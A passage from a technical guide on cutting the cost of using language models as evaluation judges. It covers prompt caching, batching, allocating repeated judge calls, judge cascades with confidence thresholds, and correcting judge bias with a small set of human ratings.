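The best large design came within 0.01 of GPT-4o mini for 40% of the price. The choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the answer format. Scoring each answer from 0 to 10 worked best. Showing each pair in both orders also helped, though it doubles the number of calls. Asking the judge to explain its choice or write its own answer first lowered agreement, so leaving these steps out improves the judge and saves money.

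That last finding may not hold for newer models. Salinas and colleagues tested models from before reasoning models became common and warn that the results could change. On the research proposals in *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5 judged better with more reasoning.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, used the tuned design with newer models. Gemini 3.1 Flash reached a κ of 0.17 against human choices at $0.47 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with 0.16 at $1.14 using Arena-Hard's prompt. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, also reached 0.17 and cost $0.25, while Qwen3.5 122B reached 0.15 and cost $4.16. All these κ values are low, partly because the chatbots were close in quality. When the researchers labelled 200 comparisons themselves, their κ with the original labels was only 0.2.

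### Putting the fixed text first

Much of a judge's prompt is the same in every call, and providers that offer prompt caching charge less for text they have recently processed. A language model's computation for each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the provider can reuse stored work only up to the first token that differs. The provider charges full price for the rest of the prompt, even if some of it is identical to text in an earlier prompt.

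Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient*, published in October 2026, describes how this affected its evaluation service. Its prompts used to begin with short instructions, followed by the output to be judged, then the grading criteria and examples. Because the output differed on every call, the match ended after a few hundred tokens. The service stores only matches of at least 1,024 tokens, so almost nothing was cached. After Microsoft moved the output to the end, the cached share of prompt tokens in its evaluations of AI agents rose from under 1% to about 70%.

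With a cached share s and a discount d, the input bill falls to this fraction of the full price:

(1 − s) + s × (1 − d)

Microsoft gives discounts of 50% to 90%, depending on the model, so at s = 0.7 the input bill is 35% to 63% lower. The new order could also have changed the judge's scores, but all 38 stayed the same in Microsoft's tests. Such a small sample is still compatible with a true rate of one changed score in 13, so a reordered prompt needs to be checked again, like any other changed prompt.

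The clinical-trial team could save more than this, because its ten variants summarise the same reports. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, a report 6,000, a summary 300 and the judge's verdict 10. With GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI charges $1 per million input tokens, $1.25 for tokens that it stores for 30 minutes, $0.05 for rereading them and $5 for output. If the report comes before the summary and the team sends the ten calls for each report one after another, the costs are:

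| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and reports, first reading | $7.00 | $8.75 |
| The same text, nine more times | $63.00 | $3.15 |
| Summaries | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Verdicts | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total for 10,000 summaries | $73.50 | $15.40 |

If the summary came before the report, only the instructions would match from one call to the next.

Providers also offer a batch service, which returns results later at a lower price. Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026) lists OpenAI's batch prices at half the standard rates, so the team would pay about $37 without caching. The two discounts may not combine. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) dropped caching from its plan because batch processing doesn't guarantee that stored text will be reused. Caching is the better choice in this example, but the batch service would be better if every prompt were different.

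### Several judgments per call, and a full bill

Sending the instructions once for several judgments saves input tokens even without a cache. Microsoft combined five or six sets of criteria in one call and used 61% to 71% fewer input tokens. Starace and colleagues tried a similar approach with *PaperBench*, having the judge give one score between 0 and 1 to each whole branch of the rubric below a certain depth. On one submission this cut the cost to a tenth and barely changed the replication score, but they also saw it work badly in some cases.

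Pterodactyl, the low-cost entry in WMT's 2026 contest, put up to 20 translated segments in each call. If the instructions took 600 tokens and each segment 150, a segment would use 750 input tokens on its own but only 180 in a group of 20. One bad translation could affect the scores of its neighbours, so a team should score a few hundred outputs both individually and in groups before relying on grouped scores.

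Garland and Berger also had the judge, GPT-5.4, give its scores without reasoning or listing errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page gives the standard prices, which make the bill for scoring the test set once:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 68.2 million | $2.50 | $170.50 |
| Output | 10.7 million | $15.00 | $160.50 |
| Total | 78.9 million | | $331.00 |

Output makes up 14% of the tokens and almost half of the cost. If reasoning had tripled the output, the bill would have been $652. The batch service would have halved the cost of the actual run to $165.50, and contest entrants can usually wait for results. These figures exclude the calls that Garland and Berger made while choosing a prompt and a model. They submitted their entry before the human ratings were available, so their paper doesn't show whether this cheap design agrees with people as well as more expensive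 ones do.

With the same token counts, the run would cost $12 with GPT-6 Luna, $122 with GPT-6.1 Terra and $1,217 with GPT-6 Astra at November 2026 prices. A single model's price can also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July 2026. Anyone who publishes the cost of a judge should therefore also give the token counts, with cached input listed separately, so that others can work out their own cost.

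## Repeated judge calls: dividing a fixed number among the outputs

A judge's score for the same output can change from one call to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), verdicts at temperature 1.0 changed on a repeat call 13.6% of the time on average. The noise varied widely between questions, and 28% of them needed at least 15 calls for a 90% reliable verdict.

Saha and colleagues ask how teams that average several judge calls per output should divide B calls among K outputs to minimize the largest error in any output's estimated average score.

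### Why noisy outputs should get more calls

Let σᵢ² be the variance of the judge's scores for output i, and nᵢ the number of calls spent on it. The average of nᵢ independent scores has a variance of σᵢ²/nᵢ. Suppose there are two outputs, with variances of 4 and 1, and ten calls:

| Calls | Variance of the first average | Variance of the second average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
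| 7 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving calls to the noisier output helps until the two variances are equal. With any number of outputs, the best division gives every average the same variance v, so nᵢ = σᵢ²/v. These numbers must add up to B, which gives

v = Σσᵢ²/B and nᵢ = B × σᵢ²/Σσᵢ²

The number of calls for each output should therefore be proportional to the variance of its scores, σᵢ². No other division can bring the variance of every average below v, because that would take more than B calls. Equal division gives a largest variance of K × (largest σᵢ²)/B, so proportional division is much better when a few outputs are much noisier than the rest.

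This rule is for teams that need a good score for every output, for example to filter out bad ones. It doesn't reduce the noise in a model's average score, which depends on the sum of the scores' variances. That sum is 1.0 for both the 5–5 and the 8–2 division, because dividing calls equally always gives the same sum as dividing them in proportion to the variance of a single call. Dividing them in proportion to the standard deviation, here 2 to 1, reduces the sum. The closest division in whole calls, 7–3, brings it down to 0.90.

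### Learning the variances along the way

A team doesn't know the variances in advance, so ROBIN-HOOD, the algorithm that Saha and colleagues propose, first spends the same number of calls on every output and estimates each variance from those scores. It then raises each estimate to a cautious upper limit, which moves closer to the estimate as the output gets more calls. It gives each further call to the output with the highest ratio of this limit to the number of calls so far, and updates its estimates after every score.

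For normally distributed scores, the researchers prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

largest error ≤ constant × √(Σσᵢ²/B × log(4KB/δ))

Apart from the logarithm, this is the error a team could reach if it knew the variances. Halving the error takes about four times as many calls.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings. Two small judge models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, scored each answer 30 times from 0 to 4 on each of four qualities. In the simulation, a call drew one of the 30 stored scores at random. These are the largest errors over the 1,000 answers, averaged over 50 runs:

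| Judge and quality | Equal division, 50,000 calls | ROBIN-HOOD, 50,000 calls | Equal division, 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, complexity | 0.385 | 0.324 | 0.266 |
| GPT, complexity | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.320 |
| Llama, correctness | 0.420 | 0.296 | 0.310 |
| GPT, correctness | 0.451 | 0.300 | 0.321 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 0.383 | 0.314 | 0.265 |
| GPT, helpfulness | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.291 |
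| Llama, verbosity | 0.523 | 0.360 | 0.369 |
| GPT, verbosity | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.322 |

Saha and colleagues conclude that their method needs about half as many calls, which is true in four of the eight rows. Under equal division, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calls, so equal division would need roughly 70,000 to 120,000 calls to match ROBIN-HOOD's results. ROBIN-HOOD therefore uses 29% to 59% fewer calls. At 100,000 calls, its advantage was smaller. For Llama's helpfulness scores, the error was 0.255 with ROBIN-HOOD, 0.265 with equal division and 0.203 with known variances.

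The length of the first phase matters a good deal. The proof requires 16 × log(4KB/δ) calls per output, which would be about 385 here, or 385,000 calls in all. The experiment used about 20 per output, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. With about 11 per output, the largest error stopped falling, and equal division had caught up by 50,000 calls. A likely reason is that the scores are whole numbers. If an output gets the same score on all 11 calls, its estimated variance is zero. The upper limit is a multiple of that estimate, so it is also zero, and the output gets no further calls. An output that gets a different score on one call in four has a 4% chance of getting 11 identical scores, and among 1,000 outputs this will happen to some.

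### Several judges with different prices

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to judges that differ in price and noise. If a team spends b dollars on an output with a judge that costs c dollars per call, it gets b/c scores, and their average has a variance of cσ²/b, where σ² is the variance of a single score. The best judge for that output is therefore the one with the lowest product of price and variance.

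Suppose a cheap judge costs 0.2 cents per call and an expensive one costs 1 cent. On a simple summary their variances are 1.0 and 0.4, so cost times variance is 0.2 for the cheap judge and 0.4 for the expensive one, and the cheap judge is the better choice. On a difficult summary the variances are 3.0 and 0.5, which gives products of 0.6 and 0.5, so the expensive judge is better. Splitting the money for one summary between the two judges is never better than spending it all on the judge with the lower product.

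The budget is then divided among the outputs much as before. Each output's share of the money should be proportional to its lowest product if the goal is to limit the largest error, or to the square root of that product if the goal is to limit the sum of squared errors.

When the variances are unknown, the algorithm tries every judge on every output a fixed number of times, estimates the standard deviations and adds a safety margin to each. Because the margin is added rather than multiplied, an output with identical scores still gets more calls. The algorithm then divides the remaining money by the rule above. With A as the sum of the lowest products, the guarantee for the largest error is

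largest error ≤ √(2 × A × log(4K/δ)/B) + terms that shrink faster as B grows

where B is now an amount of money. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when the budget is large.

The main simulation, with 1,000 outputs and ten judges, used very large budgets. Calls cost 1 unit on average, and the smallest budget was 10 million units, enough for about 10,000 calls per output. At a cent per call, that is $100 per output, which would also buy 20 human judgments at $5 each. As the budget grew, the method's error approached that of an allocation with known variances. In another simulation, learning the best judge was hardest when the noisier judges were cheaper, because the judges' products of cost and variance were then nearly equal, but picking the wrong judge also adds little error in that case.

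The experiment on HelpSteer2 scores from three judges used smaller budgets, of 2,000 to 50,000 calls. The method beat equal division for all four qualities and all three measures of error. But the experiment assumed the same price for all three judges, so it didn't test the trade-off between price and noise on real scores.

### More calls don't correct the judge

Both methods estimate a judge's average score. If that average differs from the average human rating, the expected squared error against people is

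(judge's average − people's average)² + σ²/n

If the judge's true average differs from the human rating by half a point and its scores have a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1.25 after one call, 0.50 after four and 0.26 after a hundred. More calls can't reduce it below 0.25, the square of the half-point difference. Saha and colleagues found that the scores' correlation with human ratings rose with the number of calls, but it can only rise as far as the correlation between the judge's true averages and those ratings.

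Lee and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that all judges have the same average score for an output and that this average is the true score. In their HelpSteer2 test, they used the judges' consensus as the true score and kept only answers for which all three judges had the same most common score. Even so, the errors levelled off above zero, perhaps because the judges' averages differed from that consensus.

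Real judges often differ more than this. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much across three judges as across ten runs of one judge. For faithfulness, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. If an allocation rule sent more of variant A's summaries to the judge that gives higher scores, A would look better for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the true score generally can't be recovered from biased judges without further information.

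Stable scores can also hide a dependence on the prompt's wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0. The chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to under 1%, but the variation from rewording the prompt rose almost fivefold. An allocation rule would stop calls to this judge because identical calls almost always agree. A team that does repeat calls could word the prompt differently each time to average over this variation too.

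A repeat call to a judge model may return a stored reply instead of a new judgment. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), this happened in 99.8% of repeat calls because an intermediary service saved responses. A team should check for this before concluding that its judge is perfectly consistent.

### A second call or a new output

For a team comparing two models, the alternative to a second call is to score the models on another prompt. Suppose both models answer the same n prompts and the judge scores each output r times. Let ω² be the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the real difference between the two models' scores. The estimated lead of one model over the other then has the variance

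(ω² + 2σ²/r)/n

The number of calls is N = 2nr, so this equals (2rω² + 4σ²)/N. For a fixed N, the judge's noise contributes 4σ²/N however the calls are divided. Repeating calls only increases the other part, because it leaves money for fewer prompts. With ω² = σ² = 1 and 2,000 calls:

| Calls per output | Prompts | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.063 |
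| 5 | 200 | 0.084 |

The same holds for human raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating n translated documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

The calculation changes if new outputs are expensive. If an output costs g to produce and a judge call costs c, the best number of calls per output is √(2σ²g/(ω²c)). In the example above, this is 1.4 when an output and a call cost the same. In *PaperBench*, where an attempt cost about $400 and grading it cost $66, the best number would be 3.5 with the same variances. But a *PaperBench* score averages hundreds of criteria, so the judge's noise is probably much smaller. If σ² were a twentieth of ω², grading once would be enough.

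A team that runs out of prompts can also have the models answer the same prompts again and score the new answers, which averages out the randomness of both the model and the judge. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) collected three sets of answers from each of three models and graded each set three times. A model's score had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers, but only 0.15 to 0.18 between gradings of the same set. They advise spending the money on new answers rather than on grading the same ones again. The gain can be large on a small test set. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions and needs no judge, averaging many answers per question lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 8 percentage points to between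 2 and 4.

Repeated ratings are more useful when the final figure depends on the size of the error on each item. In simulations with human ratings, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that extra ratings per item helped more than extra items when the measure was mean absolute error. Extra items helped more when the measure was the number of items on which one model did better. A plausible reason is that noise adds to absolute errors instead of cancelling out.

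### A call to a different judge

Neither new prompts nor repeat calls reduce the error caused by a judge's tendency to favour one of the models. In Anand's analysis, this part of the variance shrinks only when more judges are added. With one judge scoring MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, two models had to differ by 0.63 points on 30 prompts, or 0.54 on 80, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. By the same formula, adding prompts would never bring the threshold below about 0.48. These figures come from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, so a team with good judges should be able to detect smaller differences. When the judges compared outputs in pairs, this source of error almost disappeared, though a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first.

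Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar pattern on a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and random variation between repeat calls for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Keeping the three judges but using five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

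A team can use several judges without paying for more calls. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, rotate the judges, so that each output gets one call and every judge scores an equal share. They compared this with other ways of spending five calls per MT-Bench question, and checked how often the top-ranked of five models differed from the choice of the full five-judge panel:

| Use of the five calls | Different top model |
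|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
| The judges take turns over five answers | 20% |

The comparison assumes that all judges cost the same. It also uses the panel's average as its standard, so it would not detect a bias that all five judges share. A team that rotates judges should send both models' outputs for a given prompt to the same judge, so that a strict or generous judge affects both equally.

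## A cheap judge first, a costly judge when it is unsure

In a cascade, a cheap judge scores every output, and a costly judge scores only those on which the cheap judge has low confidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with JEV, a model from TypeSafe that costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

JEV is a decision-only judge. It writes no text, so it can't reason step by step or explain a verdict. JEV takes the material to be judged, an instruction and the permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Li and colleagues used the largest probability as JEV's confidence. In the cascade, they had JEV judge each pair of outputs in both orders and averaged the two results. If output A gets 0.97 when it comes first and 0.85 when it comes second, the confidence is 0.91.

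### JEV against sixteen other judges

The other judges were fourteen language models, which also had to give a verdict with probabilities and no explanation, and two reward models. The table compares JEV with GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers treat as the strongest judge. The figures are the percentage of verdicts that match the benchmarks' labels, and some rows share items:

| Judgment | Items | JEV | GPT-6 |
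|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 1,500 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Answer supported by a given passage (HaluEval) | 3,000 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Expert knowledge | 143 | 83.9 | 90.9 |
| Code | 1,302 | 78.8 | 91.7 |
| Mathematics | 1,179 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 98 | 68.4 | 95.9 |
| Right and wrong answer in the same style (RM-Bench) | 3,000 | 85.4 | 91.8 |
| Wrong answer more elaborately written (RM-Bench) | 3,000 | 76.6 | 90.1 |

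On a smaller set of 120 judgments, JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000, which was 0.36% of GPT-6's $12.18. The median response time was 0.15 seconds for JEV and 1.9 seconds for GPT-6.

A member of the research team also judged 183 items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. These were all the items in a sample of 990 on which at least one of the two judges disagreed with the label, plus 20 controls. On RewardBench, the human verdict favoured GPT-6 in 17 of 29 disagreements and JEV in 5, which put JEV 3.0 points behind, and on HaluEval JEV was 2.5 points behind. JEV therefore stayed within three points of GPT-6 on both tasks, but the 95% interval for RewardBench extends to 5.3 points. The check is weakened because the second rater was a language model and one of the paper's authors settled the 39 items on which the two raters differed.

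On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with verifiable answers, the human verdict matched GPT-6's in 57 of 69 disagreements and JEV's in only one, so bad labels don't explain JEV's deficit there.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared a small decision-only model with a general model of the same size on JudgeBench. The decision-only model was right 66.6% of the time. The general model was right 65.6% of the time without reasoning and 84.0% with it, so the main cause of the decision-only model's lower accuracy is probably the lack of reasoning. Reasoning took about two minutes per judgment.

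### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let e be the share of outputs that go to the costly judge. Then

cost per output = cheap fee + e × costly fee

accuracy = (1 − e) × cheap judge's accuracy on the outputs it keeps + e × costly judge's accuracy on the rest

Suppose the clinical-trial team uses a cheap judge at 0.03 cents per summary, which is about what JEV would charge for a prompt of 7,300 tokens, and a costly one at 1 cent. The cascade escalates 30% of the 10,000 summaries. With invented accuracies, the result is:

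| | Accuracy on the 70% kept | Accuracy on the 30% escalated | Overall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge only | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.860 | $3 |
| Costly judge only | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.912 | $100 |
| Cascade | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.905 | $33 |

The cascade loses accuracy only on the 70% of outputs that it leaves to the cheap judge. The costly judge would be one percentage point more accurate on those, so the overall loss is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007. The cheap judge can be poor on the other 30% without affecting the result, as long as its confidence is low enough there to send them to the costly judge.

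JEV's confidence separated the two groups fairly well. On the 990 items, JEV was right on 47.7% of those with a confidence below 0.6 and on 99.1% of those with a confidence of 1. A threshold of 0.9 sent 34% of the items to GPT-6. On the items that stayed with JEV, it scored 95.8% and GPT-6 would have scored 96.5%. On the items sent to GPT-6, JEV scored 67.9% and GPT-6 scored 82.6%.

Li and colleagues had chosen the threshold of 0.9 on 96 labelled pairs before testing the cascade on others. In the first version of their study, it escalated 46.3% of 510 new pairs and was right on 92.5%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6 alone. It thus kept 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy for 56.8% of the fee. They later enlarged the test to 1,610 pairs:

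| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

The cascade looks better in the larger test mainly because JudgeBench makes up only 17% of the pairs, down from 53% in the smaller test. The overall fee share is well above the share of pairs escalated because the harder pairs cost more to judge. Based on the table, GPT-6's fee for a JudgeBench pair was almost three times its fee for a RewardBench pair. A team that estimates its bill from the average fee will therefore underestimate it.

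The cascade's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 on RewardBench may not be real, because the human check moved the comparison between JEV and GPT-6 by 1.7 points in GPT-6's favour.

A cheap model isn't necessarily a good first judge. When Li and colleagues put GPT-4.1 mini first, its confidence was so uninformative on JudgeBench that the cascade could keep its verdicts on only 8% of pairs, and the cascade cost 98% as much as using GPT-6 alone. Six open decision-only models were about as accurate as JEV on the same judgments.

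### Setting the threshold

The idea of a judge cascade with a guarantee goes back to Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*. A team chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and collects human labels for a sample of outputs. For each possible threshold, it counts the n outputs that the judge would keep and the k of these on which the judge contradicts people. It then computes the highest true error rate that is still plausible:

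upper limit = largest R for which P(at most k errors in n outputs, if the error rate is R) ≥ δ

The team starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it as long as the upper limit stays below 10%. With δ = 0.1, the chosen threshold meets the target with at least 90% probability. If the judge keeps 100 labelled outputs and gets 5 wrong, the upper limit is 9.1% and the threshold passes, but with 6 errors it fails. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 22 kept outputs to pass.

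Simply requiring an observed error rate below 10% is not strict enough. When Jung and colleagues set a threshold that way for GPT-4 on summaries, it met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their method, which uses two cheaper judges before GPT-4, met it in 90.8%.

The guarantee covers only outputs that one of the judges gives a verdict on. With a target of 85% on Chatbot Arena, the cascade gave a verdict on 63% of pairs, because even GPT-4's confidence was too low on the rest. People also agreed less with each other on the pairs without a verdict. Dropping such pairs from a benchmark would make its test set easier.

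Measuring confidence can also cost more than the cascade saves. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge up to five times with different examples of human preferences and averaged the probabilities. The cascade cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per pair with five prompts, but only 0.66 times as much with one. Using one prompt instead of five reduced the share of pairs with a verdict only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

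Later methods keep more outputs. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the judge's probabilities over both orders and accepts a threshold if k ≤ αn − 1, where α is the permitted error rate. With 100 kept outputs and α = 0.1, this allows 9 errors instead of 5. But it keeps the error rate below 10% only on average over the labelled samples a team might have drawn, so any one team has a fair chance of exceeding 10%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the stricter kind of guarantee to a policy with two thresholds, which sends uncertain outputs to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining. All these guarantees assume that new outputs resemble the labelled ones.

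Li and colleagues instead limit how much accuracy the cascade loses compared with the costly judge. Their first rule chose the loosest threshold with an observed loss of at most two points. In simulations, the true loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of cases, however many labels they used. Their second rule required the observed loss to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit, which reduced such failures to about 5% with 96 labels.

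With 100 labels, the second rule normally passes only thresholds with no measured loss. If the cascade gets two items wrong that the costly judge gets right, and none the other way round, the estimated loss is 2 points and the cautious estimate is 4.3. But when the sample contains no losses, the standard error is zero, so the rule has no safety margin. If the true loss were 3 points, a sample of 100 items would still contain no losses about 5% of the time.

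A team can also estimate the most accuracy the cascade could lose without using human labels. The cascade's accuracy can differ from the costly judge's only where it keeps the cheap judge's verdict and the costly judge disagrees. If both judges score 1,000 summaries and there are 15 such disagreements, the loss on that sample is at most 1.5 points. Calls to the costly judge would cost $10. The check doesn't show whether either judge agrees with people.

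The researchers then ran the cascade live on two new sets of difficult questions, using 100 labelled pairs from each to set the threshold by the second rule. On the remaining 570 pairs, the cascade scored 90.2%, the same as GPT-6, while JEV alone scored 76.1%. But a cascade saves little on a task where the cheap judge is weak, and this one escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

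For questions with one right answer, the money may be better spent on a reference answer. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference once per question and asked a newer version of JEV whether each response agreed with it. On JudgeBench, this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 91.4%. Choosing the best of 16 responses this way was about as accurate as using GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and cost half a cent per question instead of 8.3 cents. On RewardBench 2, which also covers qualities such as safety and staying on topic, the reference lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%, probably because agreement with a final answer is weak evidence of those qualities.

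### When the cheap judge is confidently wrong

A cascade can't correct the cheap judge's confident mistakes, because those outputs never reach the costly judge. On RM-Bench, JEV was wrong on 3.0% of the pairs with a confidence of at least 0.9 when both answers had the same style. That figure rose to 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. A threshold chosen on same-style pairs would therefore let through more than twice as many errors on pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate.

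This can bias a comparison of models. Suppose the cascade keeps 70% of each variant's summaries, and the cheap judge wrongly approves 3% of the kept summaries by variant A and 8% of those by B, which writes more elaborately. This inflates B's approval rate by 3.5 points relative to A's. To detect the bias, the team can also send a random sample of the kept summaries to the costly judge and count the disagreements for each variant. Checking 200 summaries from each of ten variants costs $20.

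On some tasks, the judge's confidence is almost useless for predicting whether its verdict is correct. Li and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For spotting invented facts in general prose without a reference, the AUC was 0.498, which is about chance. Escalating to GPT-5.4 doesn't help there either, since it was right on only 55% of such responses in an early sample.

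The costly judge may also make the same mistakes as the cheap one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts that people had rated on a scale. Three inexpensive language models repeated JEV's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it about as often. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters had often disagreed on the same items. Still, cascades that started with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when the second judge was one of the inexpensive models. They were more useful for saving money, matching the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of nine sets.

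On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. The difference probably arises because a judge that reasons can find a mistake in a derivation but can't work out how generous the human raters were. In one set of learners' essays, human raters put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while no judge in the JEV comparison put more than 4% there. JEV's confidence was no better than chance on these essays (AUC 0.49). A clearer rubric or some examples rated by people would probably help more on such essays than a more expensive judge.

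Better prompts can rival escalation to a costlier judge. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports that adding a sentence of task-specific criteria to the prompt and combining several judgments brought nearly all the available improvement on RewardBench 2. Escalation didn't reliably beat these two techniques at a similar cost.

### Rules and lexical metrics as the first stage

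A fixed rule gives no probability, but one of its verdicts can still be highly reliable. When a program finds that a mathematical answer equals the reference, the answer is nearly always right, whereas an answer that doesn't match may be wrong or just written differently. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) therefore calls a model only when the program marks an answer wrong. This raised the share of right answers that were accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still right.

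The rule saves less when answers come in many forms. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, a program accepted only 22.2% of the answers that a Gemini model marked correct, and it did worst on lists and free text. Some failures are trivial, as in an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) where a program rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the answer had a formatting command around it.

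The second judge must also be strict, because most of the answers it receives are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language model with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on a mathematics benchmark. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the program accepts 50 of those and none of the wrong ones, so it makes 10 errors on its own. If the 50 answers it rejects go to a judge with those error rates, the judge wrongly accepts about 13 and wrongly rejects about 2. The cascade then makes 15 errors and costs more.

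Rules can also reject outputs without a judge. A program can check whether an output is valid code, is in the right language or stays within a word limit. JEV's confidence was especially poor on pairs that tested explicit formatting instructions (AUC 0.57), so a program is the better first stage for such checks.

Lexical metrics can serve as the first judge only when the answer is short and fixed, such as the name of a street. For summaries, a high or low score is not enough to judge the output, as the mortality example at the start shows. Overlap between two outputs is also a poor guide to which comparisons to escalate. Jung and colleagues found no significant difference in ROUGE-L between the pairs their cascade judged and those it left undecided.

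Whatever the first stage is, a team should measure accuracy separately for the outputs each stage decides. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), simple rules decided 52% of the cases with an F1 of 0.76, and a language model decided the harder 48% with an F1 of 0.55. The combined F1 of 0.67 is too low for the first group and too high for the second. The standard was another language model, not people. If one variant's outputs go to the second stage more often than another's, the two variants' scores also differ in accuracy.

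For the clinical-trial team, a program could reject summaries that are too long and flag those with a number that doesn't appear in the report. A flagged summary should go to the costly judge instead of being rejected, because the number may be a fair rounding, such as "about 1,200 patients" for 1,187.

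## Combining a few human ratings with many automatic scores

Repeated calls and cascades make a judge's scores steadier or cheaper, but they don't remove the judge's bias from the average. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) removes this bias with a few human ratings. The judge scores every output, people rate a random sample, and the team uses that sample to correct the judge's average. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023 as a general statistical tool. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), Gao, Sicilia and Shi applied it to comparing two systems and calculated how many human ratings it saves.

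### How the correction works

Suppose the clinical-trial team wants to know how much better variant A is than variant B. Both have summarised the same 1,000 reports, and a judge model scores all 2,000 summaries from 0 to 10. Physicians rate both summaries of 100 randomly chosen reports.

| | 100 rated reports | 900 unrated reports |
|---|---|---|
| A's average lead, physicians | 0.20 | unknown |
| A's average lead, judge | 0.50 | 0.60 |

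On the rated reports, A's lead in the judge's scores is 0.30 too high. Subtracting 0.30 from A's lead of 0.60 in the judge's scores on the other reports gives a corrected lead of 0.30.

The general formula has a weight λ that sets how much the judge's scores count. For each report, let Δh be the difference between the two human ratings and Δs the difference between the two judge scores. Then

estimated lead = average Δh (rated) + λ × (average Δs (unrated) − average Δs (rated))

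The formula gives the 0.30 from above when λ = 1, 0.25 when λ = 0.5, and the physicians' own 0.20 when λ = 0. The term in brackets compares two random parts of the same test set. Here it is 0.10, which suggests that the rated reports happened to suit A a little less than the others, so the formula raises the physicians' figure slightly.

For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. The team picks the rated reports at random, so Δs has the same expected value in both parts and the bracket averages zero. The expected value of the estimate is therefore that of Δh, which is the true lead. If the judge gave every summary by A five extra points, both averages in the bracket would rise by five and the estimate would stay the same. The judge and the physicians can also use different scales, because the bracket still averages zero.

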